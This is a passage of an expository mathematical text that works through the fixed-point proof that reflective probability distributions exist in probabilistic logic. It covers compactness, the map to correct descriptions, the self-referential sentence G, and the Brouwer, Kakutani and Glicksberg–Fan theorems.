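The same example shows why the proof fails if one adds the Gaifman condition. Each ℚₖ satisfies the condition, because its model has only the ordinary numbers. But ℚ violates it, because ℚ gives probability 1 to "there is a positive whole number n such that P('0 = 0') > 1/n" and probability 0 to every instance. The Gaifman condition compares one coordinate with infinitely many others, and the distributions in A that satisfy it do not form a closed set.

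### Point masses and their mixtures

A limit of 0s and 1s is again 0 or 1, so the point masses form a closed subset of the space, as *Definable convolution and idempotent Keisler measures* (2020) notes for Keisler measures. The set of point masses in A is therefore compact too, but it is not convex. If two of them disagree about φ, an equal mixture gives φ probability 1/2 and is not a point mass. A fixed-point theorem for convex sets therefore does not apply to the point masses alone. If it did, it would give a reflective distribution with only the values 0 and 1, which the sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 1/2" rules out.

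Finite mixtures of point masses come as close as we like to every member of A. Given ℙ in A and a number n, at most 2ⁿ combinations of affirming or denying φ₁, …, φₙ have positive probability under ℙ. For each such combination, choose a complete theory that contains it and T, and give this theory the combination's probability under ℙ. The resulting mixture agrees with ℙ on the first n sentences, so its distance from ℙ is at most 1/2ⁿ. With n = 10, for any distribution in A, some mixture of at most 1,024 complete theories is within 0.001 of it. *Definable convolution and idempotent Keisler measures II* (2022) uses the general theorem behind this fact, that in a compact convex set of this kind, mixtures of the extreme points (those that are not mixtures of two other points) come arbitrarily close to every point.

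### Why uniform convergence would not work

A stricter notion of closeness compares distributions on all sentences at once. The uniform distance between two distributions ℙ and ℚ is the least upper bound of |ℙ(φ) − ℚ(φ)| over all sentences φ, and a sequence converges uniformly if its uniform distance to the limit goes to 0.

A is not compact under the uniform distance. For j ≠ k, the distribution ℚⱼ gives "P('0 = 0') = 1/j" probability 1 and ℚₖ gives it probability 0, so their uniform distance is 1. The sequence ℚ₁, ℚ₂, ℚ₃, … therefore has no convergent subsequence, since the terms of one would have to get close to each other. The fixed-point theorem does not apply to A under this distance, even though A is still convex and closed.

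No topology on A that is strictly finer than the product topology is compact, and no strictly coarser one is Hausdorff. Suppose a strictly finer topology were compact. Any set closed in it would be compact in it, and hence compact in the product topology, which has fewer open sets. Compact sets in a Hausdorff space are closed, so the set would also be closed in the product topology, and the two topologies would be the same. The same argument proves the second claim, with the product topology as the finer of the two.

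### Weak convergence of measures

Benja Fallenstein, the commenter who built a measure on the Stone space from a coherent distribution, found the draft's choice of topology slightly unusual. According to the comment, *Some technical remarks on topological aspects of the paper*, the product topology on coherent distributions is the standard topology of weak convergence for the corresponding measures on complete theories. Measures μₖ converge weakly to μ if, for every open set U and every ε > 0, μₖ(U) is at least μ(U) − ε for all large enough k. Equivalently, the average of every continuous function under μₖ approaches its average under μ. Gannon gives this second version for Keisler measures.

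Let ℙₖ and ℙ be the distributions that correspond to μₖ and μ, so that ℙ(φ) = μ([φ]), where [φ] is the set of complete theories that contain φ.

Suppose first that ℙₖ(φ) approaches ℙ(φ) for every φ. Any open set U is a union of countably many sets [ψ₁], [ψ₂], [ψ₃], …, which we can make disjoint by removing from each one whatever the earlier ones cover. By countable additivity, for any ε > 0, finitely many of these sets, say m, have a total measure of at least μ(U) − ε/2 under μ. For large k, the measure of each of these m sets under μₖ is within ε/(2m) of its measure under μ. Their total measure under μₖ is therefore at least μ(U) − ε, and so μₖ(U) is at least μ(U) − ε.

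Now suppose μₖ converges weakly to μ. The set [φ] is open, so for any ε > 0, ℙₖ(φ) is at least ℙ(φ) − ε when k is large enough. The set [not φ] is also open, so ℙₖ(not φ) is at least ℙ(not φ) − ε for large k, which means ℙₖ(φ) is at most ℙ(φ) + ε. Hence ℙₖ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ), which completes the proof.

The space is also used outside probabilistic logic, in the theory of structural limits, which assigns limit objects to sequences of finite graphs and other structures. *A Model Theory Approach to Structural Limits* (2013) defines convergence formula by formula, and *Local-Global Convergence, an analytic and structural approach* (2018) represents the limits by probability measures on a Stone space.

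On the real line, weak convergence need not preserve the measure of a set. The point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at 0. Each of them gives the set of positive numbers measure 1, but the limit gives it measure 0, because 0 lies on the boundary of that set. In the Stone space the sets [φ] have no boundary, since [φ] and its complement are both open. The distributions ℚₖ also make P('0 = 0') equal to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but "P('0 = 0') > 0" must keep probability 1 in any limit. The limit therefore makes P('0 = 0') positive but infinitesimal.

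## The map from a distribution to those that describe it correctly

Directly finding a distribution that describes itself correctly is hard, so the proof begins with an easier problem. The map f sends each distribution ℙ in A to the set of all distributions in A that describe ℙ correctly, whether or not they describe themselves correctly.

Write R(ℙ) for the set of reflection statements of ℙ, such as "0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71" if ℙ(φ) is 0.7. Then

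f(ℙ) = {ℚ in A : ℚ(ρ) = 1 for every ρ in R(ℙ)}.

A fixed point of f is a ℙ that belongs to f(ℙ). Such a ℙ is in A, so it is coherent and gives every sentence of T probability 1. It also gives every sentence in R(ℙ) probability 1, so it satisfies the reflection condition. Conversely, any distribution that meets the theorem's three conditions is a fixed point of f. So proving the theorem amounts to showing that f has a fixed point.

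A distribution can describe ℙ correctly and still assign different probabilities from ℙ. Let θ be a sentence of L that T neither proves nor disproves, and suppose ℙ(θ) = 0.7. Every ℚ in f(ℙ) gives probability 1 to "0.69 < P('θ') < 0.71", but ℚ(θ) can be any number from 0 to 1. Similarly, someone can know that a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and still be sure that it will stay dry. If ℚ(θ) = 0, then ℚ does not describe itself correctly, because it gives probability 1 to P('θ') being near 0.7.

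No ℚ describes two different distributions. Suppose ℚ were in both f(ℙ₁) and f(ℙ₂), with ℙ₁(φ) < ℙ₂(φ) for some φ. Then for any rational c between the two values, ℚ would give probability 1 to the contradictory sentences "P('φ') < c" and "P('φ') > c". Some members of A, such as the point mass from a model in which P returns 17 everywhere, describe no distribution.

### Every distribution has a correct description

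To show that f(ℙ) is non-empty, it is enough to find one model of T in which every sentence of R(ℙ) is true. The point mass on the complete theory of that model gives probability 1 to T and to R(ℙ), so it belongs to f(ℙ).

Interpreting P as ℙ itself in a model of T can fail, because ℙ(φ) may be an irrational number that the model does not contain. If T is Peano arithmetic, for instance, the model may have only whole numbers and the fractions built from them. We can avoid this problem by satisfying finitely many reflection statements at a time.

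Any finite set of sentences from R(ℙ) concerns only finitely many sentences φ₁, …, φₖ. The intervals given for each φᵢ all contain ℙ(φᵢ), so they overlap in an open interval around ℙ(φᵢ), which contains a rational number rᵢ. For example, if ℙ(φ₁) is 1/√2, or about 0.7071, and the two statements about φ₁ are "0.7 < P('φ₁') < 0.71" and "0.707 < P('φ₁') < 0.72", the overlap runs from 0.707 to 0.71 and r₁ could be 0.708.

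We take any model of T, as a theory in L, and interpret P by a finite table that returns rᵢ at the number of φᵢ and 0 everywhere else. Different sentences have different numbers, so no entries conflict. The chosen reflection statements are true because of how we chose the rᵢ. The sentences of T are still true because they do not contain P.

So every finite subset of T ∪ R(ℙ) has a model, and by the compactness theorem, T ∪ R(ℙ) has one too. In this model, P('φ') lies in every rational interval around ℙ(φ), so it equals ℙ(φ) or differs from it by an infinitesimal. The argument needs compactness because no single finite table comes that close for every φ.

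The argument does not use the coherence of ℙ. If a function gave both φ and "not φ" the value 0.9, T would still have a model in which P('φ') and P('not φ') are both about 0.9, because no axiom of T forces P to behave like a probability.

A reader commenting under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* wondered whether adding the reflection statements to T might make it inconsistent, since adding certain general statements about P does. Fallenstein answered that the theorem rules this out. If T and R(ℙ) contradicted each other, no complete theory would contain both, so no coherent distribution could give all their statements probability 1. This argument covers the reflective ℙ that the theorem provides. The finite tables give a more elementary argument that does not depend on the theorem and covers every ℙ in A.

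### Axioms that mention P

The argument relied on T having no axioms about P, so T cannot include induction for formulas that contain P. The induction axiom for a formula B(x) states that if B holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then B holds of every number. The comprehension axioms of ZFC, which state that the elements of a given set that satisfy a given formula form a set, are likewise restricted to formulas that do not contain P.

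T has no induction axioms for formulas that contain P, so it has some odd models. One is a model of Peano arithmetic that has numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, with P interpreted as the function that returns 0 at the ordinary numbers and 1 at the rest. In this model, no number is the smallest x with P(x) = 1, since subtracting 1 from a non-ordinary number leaves another non-ordinary number. Induction for the formula "P(x) = 0" would exclude this model.

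Fallenstein raised the problem in the same discussion and at first proposed to allow any T in L' that is consistent with each possible reflection statement, but then saw that this condition was too weak. Let ρ and σ be two reflection statements of the same ℙ, and let T contain the axiom "not ρ or not σ". This axiom may be consistent with ρ and with σ separately, but never with both, so f(ℙ) would be empty. The repaired condition required T to be consistent with the whole set R(ℙ), for every coherent ℙ.

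Christiano doubted that comprehension for formulas with P would meet this condition. His example was an axiom that provides a set S such that, for every x, "x is in S" has the same probability as "x is not in x". If x is S, then "S is in S" has the same probability as its negation, so P must assign it probability 1/2. The axiom therefore contradicts the reflection statements of every ℙ that assigns "S is in S" any other probability.

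Fallenstein replied that the two were talking about different axioms. Christiano's belonged to a separate attempt, not covered in the draft, at a set theory in which every formula defines a set. Ordinary comprehension only picks out part of a set one already has. Given a set of sentences, for example, it would provide the set of those whose P-value is above 1/2, which does not constrain the values themselves. To show that ZFC with such axioms meets the condition, Fallenstein took a standard model of ZFC, one in which membership is actual membership, and interpreted P as ℙ. This argument convinced Christiano.

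Fallenstein's argument requires more than the consistency of ZFC. It requires a standard model, which a consistent theory need not have. That model must also contain the function ℙ as a set, because otherwise comprehension for formulas with P may fail in it.

The finite tables avoid both assumptions. Suppose the table has the entries r₁, …, rₖ at the numbers n₁, …, nₖ. In that model, "P(x) = y" is true exactly when

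(x = n₁ and y = r₁) or … or (x = nₖ and y = rₖ) or (x is none of n₁, …, nₖ and y = 0).

This formula does not contain P. If we substitute it wherever P occurs in a formula B of L', we get a formula B* of L that is true of the same objects in the model. Induction for B therefore holds in the model exactly when induction for B* does, and induction for B* is an axiom of T. The same argument works for comprehension. So each finite table gives a model of T together with induction and comprehension for all formulas of L', and the compactness argument works as before. The set A is still non-empty, because the function that returns 0 everywhere is an empty table.

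The other parts of the proof do not use the assumption that P does not appear in the axioms of T. The theorem therefore also holds for Peano arithmetic with induction for all formulas of L', and for ZFC with its axioms extended in the same way. But it fails for some consistent theories in L'. For example, if T contained the axiom "P('0 = 0') = 0", f(ℙ) would be empty for every ℙ in A, since each such ℙ assigns probability 1 to "0 = 0".

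### Convexity, and a doubt about it

Suppose ℚ₁ and ℚ₂ are in f(ℙ). Their mixture with weights t and 1 − t is in A because A is convex. Since ℙ is fixed, ℚ₁ and ℚ₂ both give probability 1 to the same sentences, those in R(ℙ). The mixture gives each of these sentences probability t + (1 − t) = 1, so it is also in f(ℙ). Therefore f(ℙ) is convex.

The list changes if we mix reflective distributions with each other, and the public objection to the convexity of A was based on this. A mathematician commenting under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considered, for each φ, a and b, the set of all ℙ that satisfy the single condition "if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1". This set is not convex. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, a distribution that gives φ probability 0.2 and "0.4 < P('φ') < 0.6" probability 0 satisfies the condition, and so does one that gives them 0.8 and 0, because 0.2 and 0.8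 are outside the interval. An equal mixture of the two gives them 0.5 and 0, which violates the condition. He granted that infinitely many non-convex sets might still have a convex intersection, but did not see why these should.

The reply was that a mixture of two probability measures is again a probability measure, so A is convex. It also suggested that he had been considering arbitrary points of the cube, including incoherent ones. That seems slightly wrong, because his sets impose reflection, which membership in A does not require.

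No mixture of two different reflective distributions, with weights strictly between 0 and 1, is reflective. Suppose ℙ₁ and ℙ₂ are both reflective and ℙ₁(φ) < ℙ₂(φ) for some sentence φ. Any such mixture gives φ a probability m strictly between these two values. Choose rational numbers a and b with ℙ₁(φ) < a < m < b < ℙ₂(φ). By reflection, ℙ₁ assigns probability 1 to "P('φ') < a", and ℙ₂ assigns probability 1 to "P('φ') > b". Both therefore assign probability 0 to "a < P('φ') < b", and so does the mixture. But since a < m < b, a reflective mixture would have to assign that sentence probability 1.

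If T leaves a sentence θ undecided, there is more than one reflective distribution. Applying the theorem to T with θ added gives one with ℙ(θ) = 1, and applying it to T with "not θ" added gives one with ℙ(θ) = 0. So the set of reflective distributions is not convex, and the proof could not have used it in place of A.

### The closed graph

The graph of f is the set of all pairs (ℙ, ℚ) with ℚ in f(ℙ). To show that it is closed, suppose that ℙₙ converges to ℙ, ℚₙ converges to ℚ, and ℚₙ is in f(ℙₙ) for every n. We must show that ℚ is in f(ℙ).

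1. ℚ is in A, because A is closed.
2. Let ρ be any sentence in R(ℙ), say "a < P('φ') < b". Then a < ℙ(φ) < b.
3. Since ℙₙ(φ) converges to ℙ(φ), and ℙ(φ) lies inside an open interval, ℙₙ(φ) lies in the same interval for all large enough n. For these n, ρ is also a reflection statement of ℙₙ.
4. So ℚₙ(ρ) = 1 for all large enough n.
5. Since ℚₙ(ρ) converges to ℚ(ρ), we have ℚ(ρ) = 1.

This holds for every ρ in R(ℙ), so ℚ is in f(ℙ).

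Step 3 needs open intervals. With closed intervals, the reflection statement "0.3 ≤ P('φ') ≤ 0.5" would apply to a distribution that gives φ probability exactly 0.3. If ℙₙ(φ) is 0.3 − 1/n, the values converge to 0.3 but are all below it. The statement would then apply to the limit ℙ but to none of the ℙₙ, so the ℚₙ could all give it probability 0.

Fallenstein proposed this argument by limits, thinking it clearer than the one in the draft, and Christiano adopted it. The mathematician who had asked about convexity checked that limits of sequences are enough to prove the graph closed. Sequences are enough because the topology can be defined by a distance.

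One can also prove that the graph of f is closed without using sequences. Suppose ℙ and ℚ are in A, but ℚ is not in f(ℙ). Then ℚ assigns probability below 1 to some sentence "a < P('φ') < b" in R(ℙ). If ℙ'(φ) lies strictly between a and b, and ℚ' assigns that sentence probability below 1, then (ℙ', ℚ') is outside the graph too. These pairs form an open set around (ℙ, ℚ), so the complement of the graph is open. This proof would also work for uncountable languages.

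If every ℙₙ is the same ℙ, the closed graph property says that f(ℙ) is itself closed, and hence compact.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let G now be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3". Yudkowsky called it the Whitely sentence and phrased it as "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." We can calculate the effect of f completely for this sentence. Suppose ℙ(G) = p, and let ℚ be in f(ℙ).

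If p is below 0.3, pick a rational c between p and 0.3. The sentence "−1 < P('G') < c" is in R(ℙ), so ℚ gives it probability 1. It implies P('G') < 0.3, which is equivalent to G, so ℚ(G) = 1. If p is above 0.3, the same reasoning gives "P('G') > 0.3" probability 1, so ℚ(G) = 0.

If p is exactly 0.3, the statements in R(ℙ) about G restrict P('G') to intervals that extend to both sides of 0.3, so a finite table can put the value of P('G') slightly below 0.3, which makes G true, or at 0.3, which makes G false. By compactness, T and R(ℙ) together have a model where G is true and another where G is false. These models give point masses in f(ℙ) with ℚ(G) = 1 and ℚ(G) = 0. Since f(ℙ) is convex, mixtures of the two give ℚ(G) every value from 0 to 1.

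The table compares f with a stricter map that requires exact reflection. Under that map, whenever ℙ(φ) is a rational number r, ℚ must also give probability 1 to "P('φ') = r".

| ℙ(G) | Possible values of ℚ(G) under f | Under exact reflection |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 1 | 1 (for rational values) |
| exactly 0.3 | everything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| above 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

At a fixed point of f, the probability of G must be one of the values that f can return for G when given that probability. Only 0.3 meets this condition, so every reflective distribution gives G probability exactly 0.3. The same calculation works for any threshold above 0 and up to 1. With threshold 1, it gives the earlier result that ℙ(λ) = 1.

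Under exact reflection, no value of ℙ(G) is mapped to itself. If ℙ(G) is 0.3, then P('G') must be exactly 0.3, so "P('G') < 0.3" is false and ℚ(G) is 0. The graph of this stricter map is not closed, because the rational inputs 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on converge to 0.3 and all have output 1, but the pair (0.3, 1) is not in the graph.

Adding that missing pair closes the graph for G, but the input 0.3 then has only the outputs 0 and 1, so 0.3 is still not one of its own outputs. Allowing mixtures of 0 and 1 adds all the values between them, including 0.3, and this gives f. G needs both the closed graph and convexity to have a solution. MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. For G, the loophole is the input 0.3, where f allows more outputs than exact reflection does.

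The graph of f is closed, but f is not continuous in the stronger sense that, whenever ℙₙ converges to ℙ, every member of f(ℙ) is a limit of members of f(ℙₙ). For example, if ℙₙ(G) approaches 0.3 from below, every member of every f(ℙₙ) gives G probability 1, so any limit of these members does too. But f(ℙ) also contains distributions that give G other probabilities, including 0.3, which is the probability a fixed point must give G.

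A reflective ℙ has ℙ(G) = 0.3, so by equivalence it assigns probability 0.3 to "P('G') < 0.3" and 0.7 to "P('G') ≥ 0.3". It also assigns probability 1 to P('G') lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001. Yudkowsky paraphrases this as a 30% chance of being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit over, though the second part should read "at or a tiny bit over". One commenter's friend, a physics student, guessed that the answer ought to be like a delta function around 30%, an idealised spike with all its weight at one point. This is correct in real numbers, because only infinitesimals separate the 30% of the weight just below 0.3 from the rest.

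Under exact reflection, changing "less than 30%" to "less than or equal to 30%" would not give the sentence a stable solution, although another commenter under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* thought it would. The output at 0.3 would change from 0 to 1, so 0.3 would still not be a fixed point.

Applying f repeatedly from ℙ(G) = 0.5 never reaches the fixed point. Every choice of output assigns G probability 0, the next step gives 1, the next 0, and the values alternate forever. A reader had wondered whether mathematics could treat "This statement is false" as a cycle of this kind, and others pointed to revision theories of truth, which study how such sentences change value when they are re-evaluated repeatedly. Someone else recalled connecting the output of a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, to its own input. He had expected it to oscillate, but it settled at a voltage between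 the two. A real gate's output falls steeply but without a jump as its input rises, so the input and output agree at some intermediate voltage. For G, they can agree at 0.3 because the outputs allowed there form a whole interval that Includes 0.3.

A reader suggested investigating closed intervals, and Christiano replied that they had tried them "a fair bit" without success. Closed intervals cannot work on both sides of the condition, as G shows. If ℙ(G) were 0.3, then "0.2 ≤ P('G') ≤ 0.3" and "0.3 ≤ P('G') ≤ 0.4" would both have probability 1. Together they imply that P('G') is exactly 0.3, which makes G false and gives it probability 0. Other values of ℙ(G) fail for the same reasons as before. Closing only the intervals in the quoted sentences, so that a < ℙ(φ) < b implies ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) = 1, is possible but makes no difference, because applying that version to a slightly narrower interval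 around ℙ(φ) gives the original one.

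## From Brouwer to Kakutani to infinitely many dimensions

It remains to show that f has a fixed point. A theorem about set-valued maps in infinitely many dimensions provides one. That theorem follows from Kakutani's theorem about set-valued maps in finitely many dimensions, which follows from Brouwer's theorem about ordinary continuous functions.

### Brouwer's theorem

Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function g from K to itself has a fixed point, a point x with g(x) = x.

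If K is the interval from 0 to 1, the intermediate value theorem is enough. The difference g(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere in the interval.

In higher dimensions one can use Sperner's lemma, a fact about labelled triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. *Combinatorial Proof of Kakutani's Fixed Point Theorem* (Shmalo, 2018) states it for any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the lemma applies to a triangle with corners numbered 0, 1 and 2 that is cut into smaller triangles meeting only along whole edges or at corners. Every corner of every small triangle is labelled 0, 1 or 2. The corners of the large triangle keep their own numbers, and each labelled point on one of its sides has the number of one of that side's two ends. Under these conditions, some small triangle has all three labels.

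To prove this, we count the edges of each small triangle whose ends are labelled 0 and 1, and add up the counts. A triangle with all three labels has one such edge, and any other triangle has none or two, so the total is odd exactly when the number of triangles with all three labels is odd. Each such edge inside the large triangle belongs to two small triangles and adds 2 to the total, so only those on the boundary affect whether the total is odd. These all lie on the side from corner 0 to corner 1. The labels along this side start at 0 and end at 1, so they change an odd number of times. The number of triangles with all three labels is therefore odd, so there is at least one.

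To prove Brouwer's theorem, we describe each point v of the large triangle by its weights v₀, v₁ and v₂ on the three corners, which are non-negative and add up to 1. We label v with some i for which vᵢ > 0 and the ith weight of g(v) is at most vᵢ. There is always such an i, since otherwise the weights of g(v) would add up to more than 1. This labelling satisfies Sperner's conditions, so some small triangle has all three labels. If we cut the large triangle ever more finely, compactness gives a sequence of such small triangles that shrink to a single point x. By continuity, no weight of g(x) exceeds the corresponding weight of x. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so they are equal and g(x) = x.

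The same argument works in n dimensions with n + 1 labels. It covers all compact convex sets, because each is a continuously deformed simplex (a point, segment, triangle, tetrahedron and so on).

### Kakutani's theorem

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps. K is again a non-empty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions, and h assigns to each x in K a non-empty, convex subset h(x) of K. If the graph of h is closed, then some x belongs to h(x). Brouwer's theorem is the case where every h(x) is a single point.

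Many versions of the theorem require the sets h(x) to be closed and h to be upper semicontinuous, instead of requiring a closed graph. Upper semicontinuity means that for every x and every ε > 0, all of h(z) lies within ε of h(x) once z is close enough to x. On a compact set, the two versions of the requirement are equivalent. Suppose the graph is closed but upper semicontinuity fails at x. Then for some ε > 0 there are points zₖ converging to x and points yₖ in h(zₖ) that are all at least ε away from h(x). Some subsequence of the yₖ converges to a point y, which is also at least ε away from h(x). But y is in h(x) because the graph is closed, which is a contradiction. Conversely, suppose h is upper semicontinuous with closed values, zₖ converges to x, and points yₖ in h(zₖ) converge to y. Then y is within ε of h(x) for every ε > 0, so y is in h(x) because h(x) is closed.

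According to Shmalo, Kakutani's original proof applied Brouwer's theorem to single-valued maps built from the set-valued map. One can build them with triangulations. Let K be a simplex in n dimensions.

1. Cut K into small simplexes. At each corner v of a small simplex, choose one point of h(v). Define a continuous function g from K to itself by giving each mixture of the corners of a small simplex the same mixture of the points chosen at those corners.
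2. By Brouwer's theorem, g has a fixed point. This point is a mixture of the n + 1 points chosen at the corners of the small simplex that contains it.
3. Repeat this with finer and finer triangulations. By compactness, there is a subsequence along which the fixed points converge to some x, and the n + 1 chosen points and their n + 1 weights also converge.
4. The small simplexes shrink, so their corners converge to x too. Since the graph of h is closed, the limits of the chosen points belong to h(x). The point x is a mixture of these limits, and h(x) is convex, so x belongs to h(x).

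The sentence G, equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", gives a one-dimensional example. Here h sends every number below 0.3 to 1, every number above 0.3 to 0, and 0.3 itself to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If we cut the interval into four equal pieces, the chosen values are 1 at 0 and 0.25, and 0 at 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the function g falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, and its fixed point is 0.4. With 16, 64 and 256 pieces the fixed points are about 0.294, 0.308 and 0.2996. Each fixed point is a mixture of the chosen values 1 and 0, with weights that approach 0.3 and 0.7. The limit, 0.3, is also a mixture of 1 and 0, which both belong to h(0.3), so 0.3 belongs to h(0.3) by convexity.

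Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems*, do not use triangulations. They cover K with finitely many small balls and, for each ball, choose a point from the set that h assigns to its centre. They then define a continuous function whose value at x is a weighted average of the points chosen for the balls that contain x, with weights that vary continuously. By Carathéodory's theorem, every such average in n dimensions can be written using at most n + 1 of the points. This keeps the number of points bounded as the balls shrink, which the passage to the limit requires. To show that these functions have fixed points, they use the Hartman–Stampacchia theorem, which they prove is equivalent to Brouwer's, and they note that Brouwer's theorem would also work.

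Labelling the triangulation directly, without first building a continuous function, works less well. Shmalo observes that a simplex with all the labels carries too little information when the map is set-valued. In two dimensions, suppose we label each point v as before, but use a chosen member of h(v) in place of g(v). In the limit we get three members of h(x). The first puts weight at most x₀ on corner 0, the second at most x₁ on corner 1, and the third at most x₂ on corner 2. If x is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the first two could both be (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and the third (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). All three put weight below 1/3 on corner 0, so no mixture of them equals x, and the convexity of h(x) doesn't show that x is in h(x). Shmalo avoids this with a stronger lemma that also restricts the labels inside the figure.

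*Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (2016) separates the proof into two parts. The first part, which has a constructive version, uses an approximate form of Brouwer's theorem to find points as close as we like to their own image sets. The second part gets an exact fixed point from these approximate ones. It requires a compactness principle equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. No algorithm can find such a path in general.

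### What goes wrong without each condition

Each condition in Kakutani's theorem is necessary, even in one dimension.

The values must be convex, as shown by the version of the map for G whose only outputs at 0.3 are 0 and 1. It has a closed graph but no fixed point. The proof works up to the last step, which requires 0.3, a mixture of 0 and 1, to be one of the outputs at 0.3, and it is not.

The function x/2 on the interval (0,1] shows why compactness is needed. It is continuous and maps the interval into itself, but the only solution of x/2 = x is 0, which is not in the interval. If we add 0 to the interval and send it to 1, the interval becomes compact, but the function still has no fixed point. Its graph is now not closed, because it contains the pairs (1/k, 1/(2k)) but not their limit (0, 0).

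An interval can also fail to be compact because it is unbounded. The function x + 1 has no fixed point on the numbers from 0 upwards.

In finitely many dimensions, every closed and bounded set is compact, but in infinitely many dimensions this can fail. An example is the set of all infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) for which s = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + … is at most 1, where the distance between two sequences is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. This set is closed, bounded and convex. The function that sends x to (√(1 − s), x₁, x₂, …) is continuous, and it maps the set into itself because the squares in its output always add up to 1. At a fixed point, s would therefore be 1, and the first term would be √(1 − 1) = 0. The second term of the output is x₁, so it would also be 0, and so would every later term. But then s would be 0, which is a contradiction, so the function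 has no fixed point. The existence proof therefore needs A to be compact, not just closed and bounded.

### The extension to infinitely many dimensions

Kakutani's own theorem does not cover A, because A may not fit into a finite-dimensional space. If T is Peano arithmetic, the point masses ℚ₁, ℚ₂, ℚ₃, … used earlier show this. Among them, only ℚₖ gives "P('0 = 0') = 1/k" a positive probability, so none is a linear combination of the others, and each adds a dimension.

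In the public discussion of the draft, the mathematician who had questioned the convexity of A noticed that it cited the wrong theorem. He recommended the infinite-dimensional versions by Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, and advised checking their additional hypotheses. Another commenter cited Corollary 17.55 in the textbook *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* by Charalambos Aliprantis and Kim Border.

In 1952, Glicksberg and Fan published extensions of Kakutani's theorem that allow K to be any non-empty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space. If h assigns a non-empty, convex subset of K to every point of K, and the graph of h is closed, then some x in K belongs to h(x).

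As an intermediate step, Bohnenblust and Karlin extended Kakutani's theorem to Banach spaces (Tu, Mu and colleagues, 2025, *The random Kakutani fixed point theorem in random normed modules*). A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of length in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Bohnenblust and Karlin's version would be enough for the draft. Each ℙ in A can be mapped to the sequence ½ℙ(φ₁), ¼ℙ(φ₂), ⅛ℙ(φ₃), …, which belongs to the Banach space of all sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum, with that sum as the length. The distance between two such sequences is the distance d(ℙ, ℚ) defined earlier. Since A is compact under d and the map preserves mixtures, A becomes a compact convex subset of a Banach space.

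### Completing the existence proof

The earlier sections established all the hypotheses for A and f:

- A is non-empty, convex and compact, and it lies in a locally convex Hausdorff space;
- f(ℙ) is a non-empty, convex subset of A for every ℙ in A;
- the graph of f is closed.

So f has a fixed point, which is a reflective distribution. This proves the theorem of Christiano and his co-authors.

To go from finitely to infinitely many dimensions for f, we call two distributions n-close if their values differ by at most 1/n at each of the first n sentences.

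1. Fix n. There is a finite list of members of A such that every member of A is n-close to one on the list. Otherwise we could choose an infinite sequence in A with no two terms n-close, and it would have no convergent subsequence.
2. Let C be the set of all mixtures of the distributions on the list. C is compact and convex, it has finitely many dimensions, and it lies inside A because A is convex.
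3. For each ℙ in C, let fₙ(ℙ) be the set of all members of C that are n-close to some member of f(ℙ). This set is non-empty, because any member of f(ℙ) is n-close to a distribution on the list. It is convex, because if two distributions are n-close to two members of f(ℙ), any mixture of the first two is n-close to the same mixture of the other two.
4. The graph of fₙ is closed. Suppose inputs ℙₖ converge to ℙ, outputs ℚₖ converge to ℚ, and each ℚₖ is n-close to some ℚₖ' in f(ℙₖ). By compactness, a subsequence of the ℚₖ' converges to some ℚ'. The closed graph of f puts ℚ' in f(ℙ), and ℚ is n-close to ℚ'.
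5. Kakutani's theorem now gives a distribution in C that belongs to its own image under fₙ. Hence it is n-close to some member of its own image under f.
6. Do this for every n. Some subsequence of the resulting distributions converges to a member ℙ of A. The nearby members of their image sets converge to the same ℙ, since the differences at the first n sentences are at most 1/n. The closed graph of f then puts ℙ in f(ℙ).

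In a general locally convex space, small convex neighbourhoods replace n-closeness. Step 3 works because these neighbourhoods are convex, so this is where the proof uses local convexity. If the topology does not come from a distance, the proof also has to replace sequences with a more general kind of limit.

### A theorem with a similar name

The Markov–Kakutani theorem is a different result, about families of continuous affine functions from a compact convex set to itself. A function is affine if it sends every mixture of two points to the same mixture of their images. If every two functions in the family commute, meaning that the order in which we apply them does not matter, then all the functions share a fixed point.

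For a single affine function S, one can find a fixed point by averaging the first k terms of the sequence x, S(x), S(S(x)), and so on, starting from any x. Applying S to this average drops the first term and adds a new one at the end, which changes the average by only 1/k times the difference between those two terms. This change goes to 0 as k grows, so any limit of the averages is a fixed point.

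This method does not work for f, which is set-valued and far from affine. It sends distributions that give G probability 0.1 to distributions that give it 1, and those that give it 0.5 to distributions that give it 0. Mixing the two inputs with weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives G probability 0.2, so the outputs give it probability 1, whereas an affine function would give 0.75. Averaging also fails, because when repeated application of f makes the probability of G alternate between 0 and 1, the averages approach 0.5, not 0.3.

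### A proof with only finitely many dimensions at a time

We can also use Kakutani's finite-dimensional theorem to prove that a reflective distribution exists, by requiring reflection for finitely many sentences at a time and then applying compactness.

Let F be a finite set of sentences of L'. A table on F assigns a number to each sentence in F, and a distribution's table on F lists its values on those sentences. Let A_F be the set of tables on F that come from members of A. This set is the projection of A onto the coordinates in F, so it is non-empty, compact and convex, and its dimension is at most the number of sentences in F.

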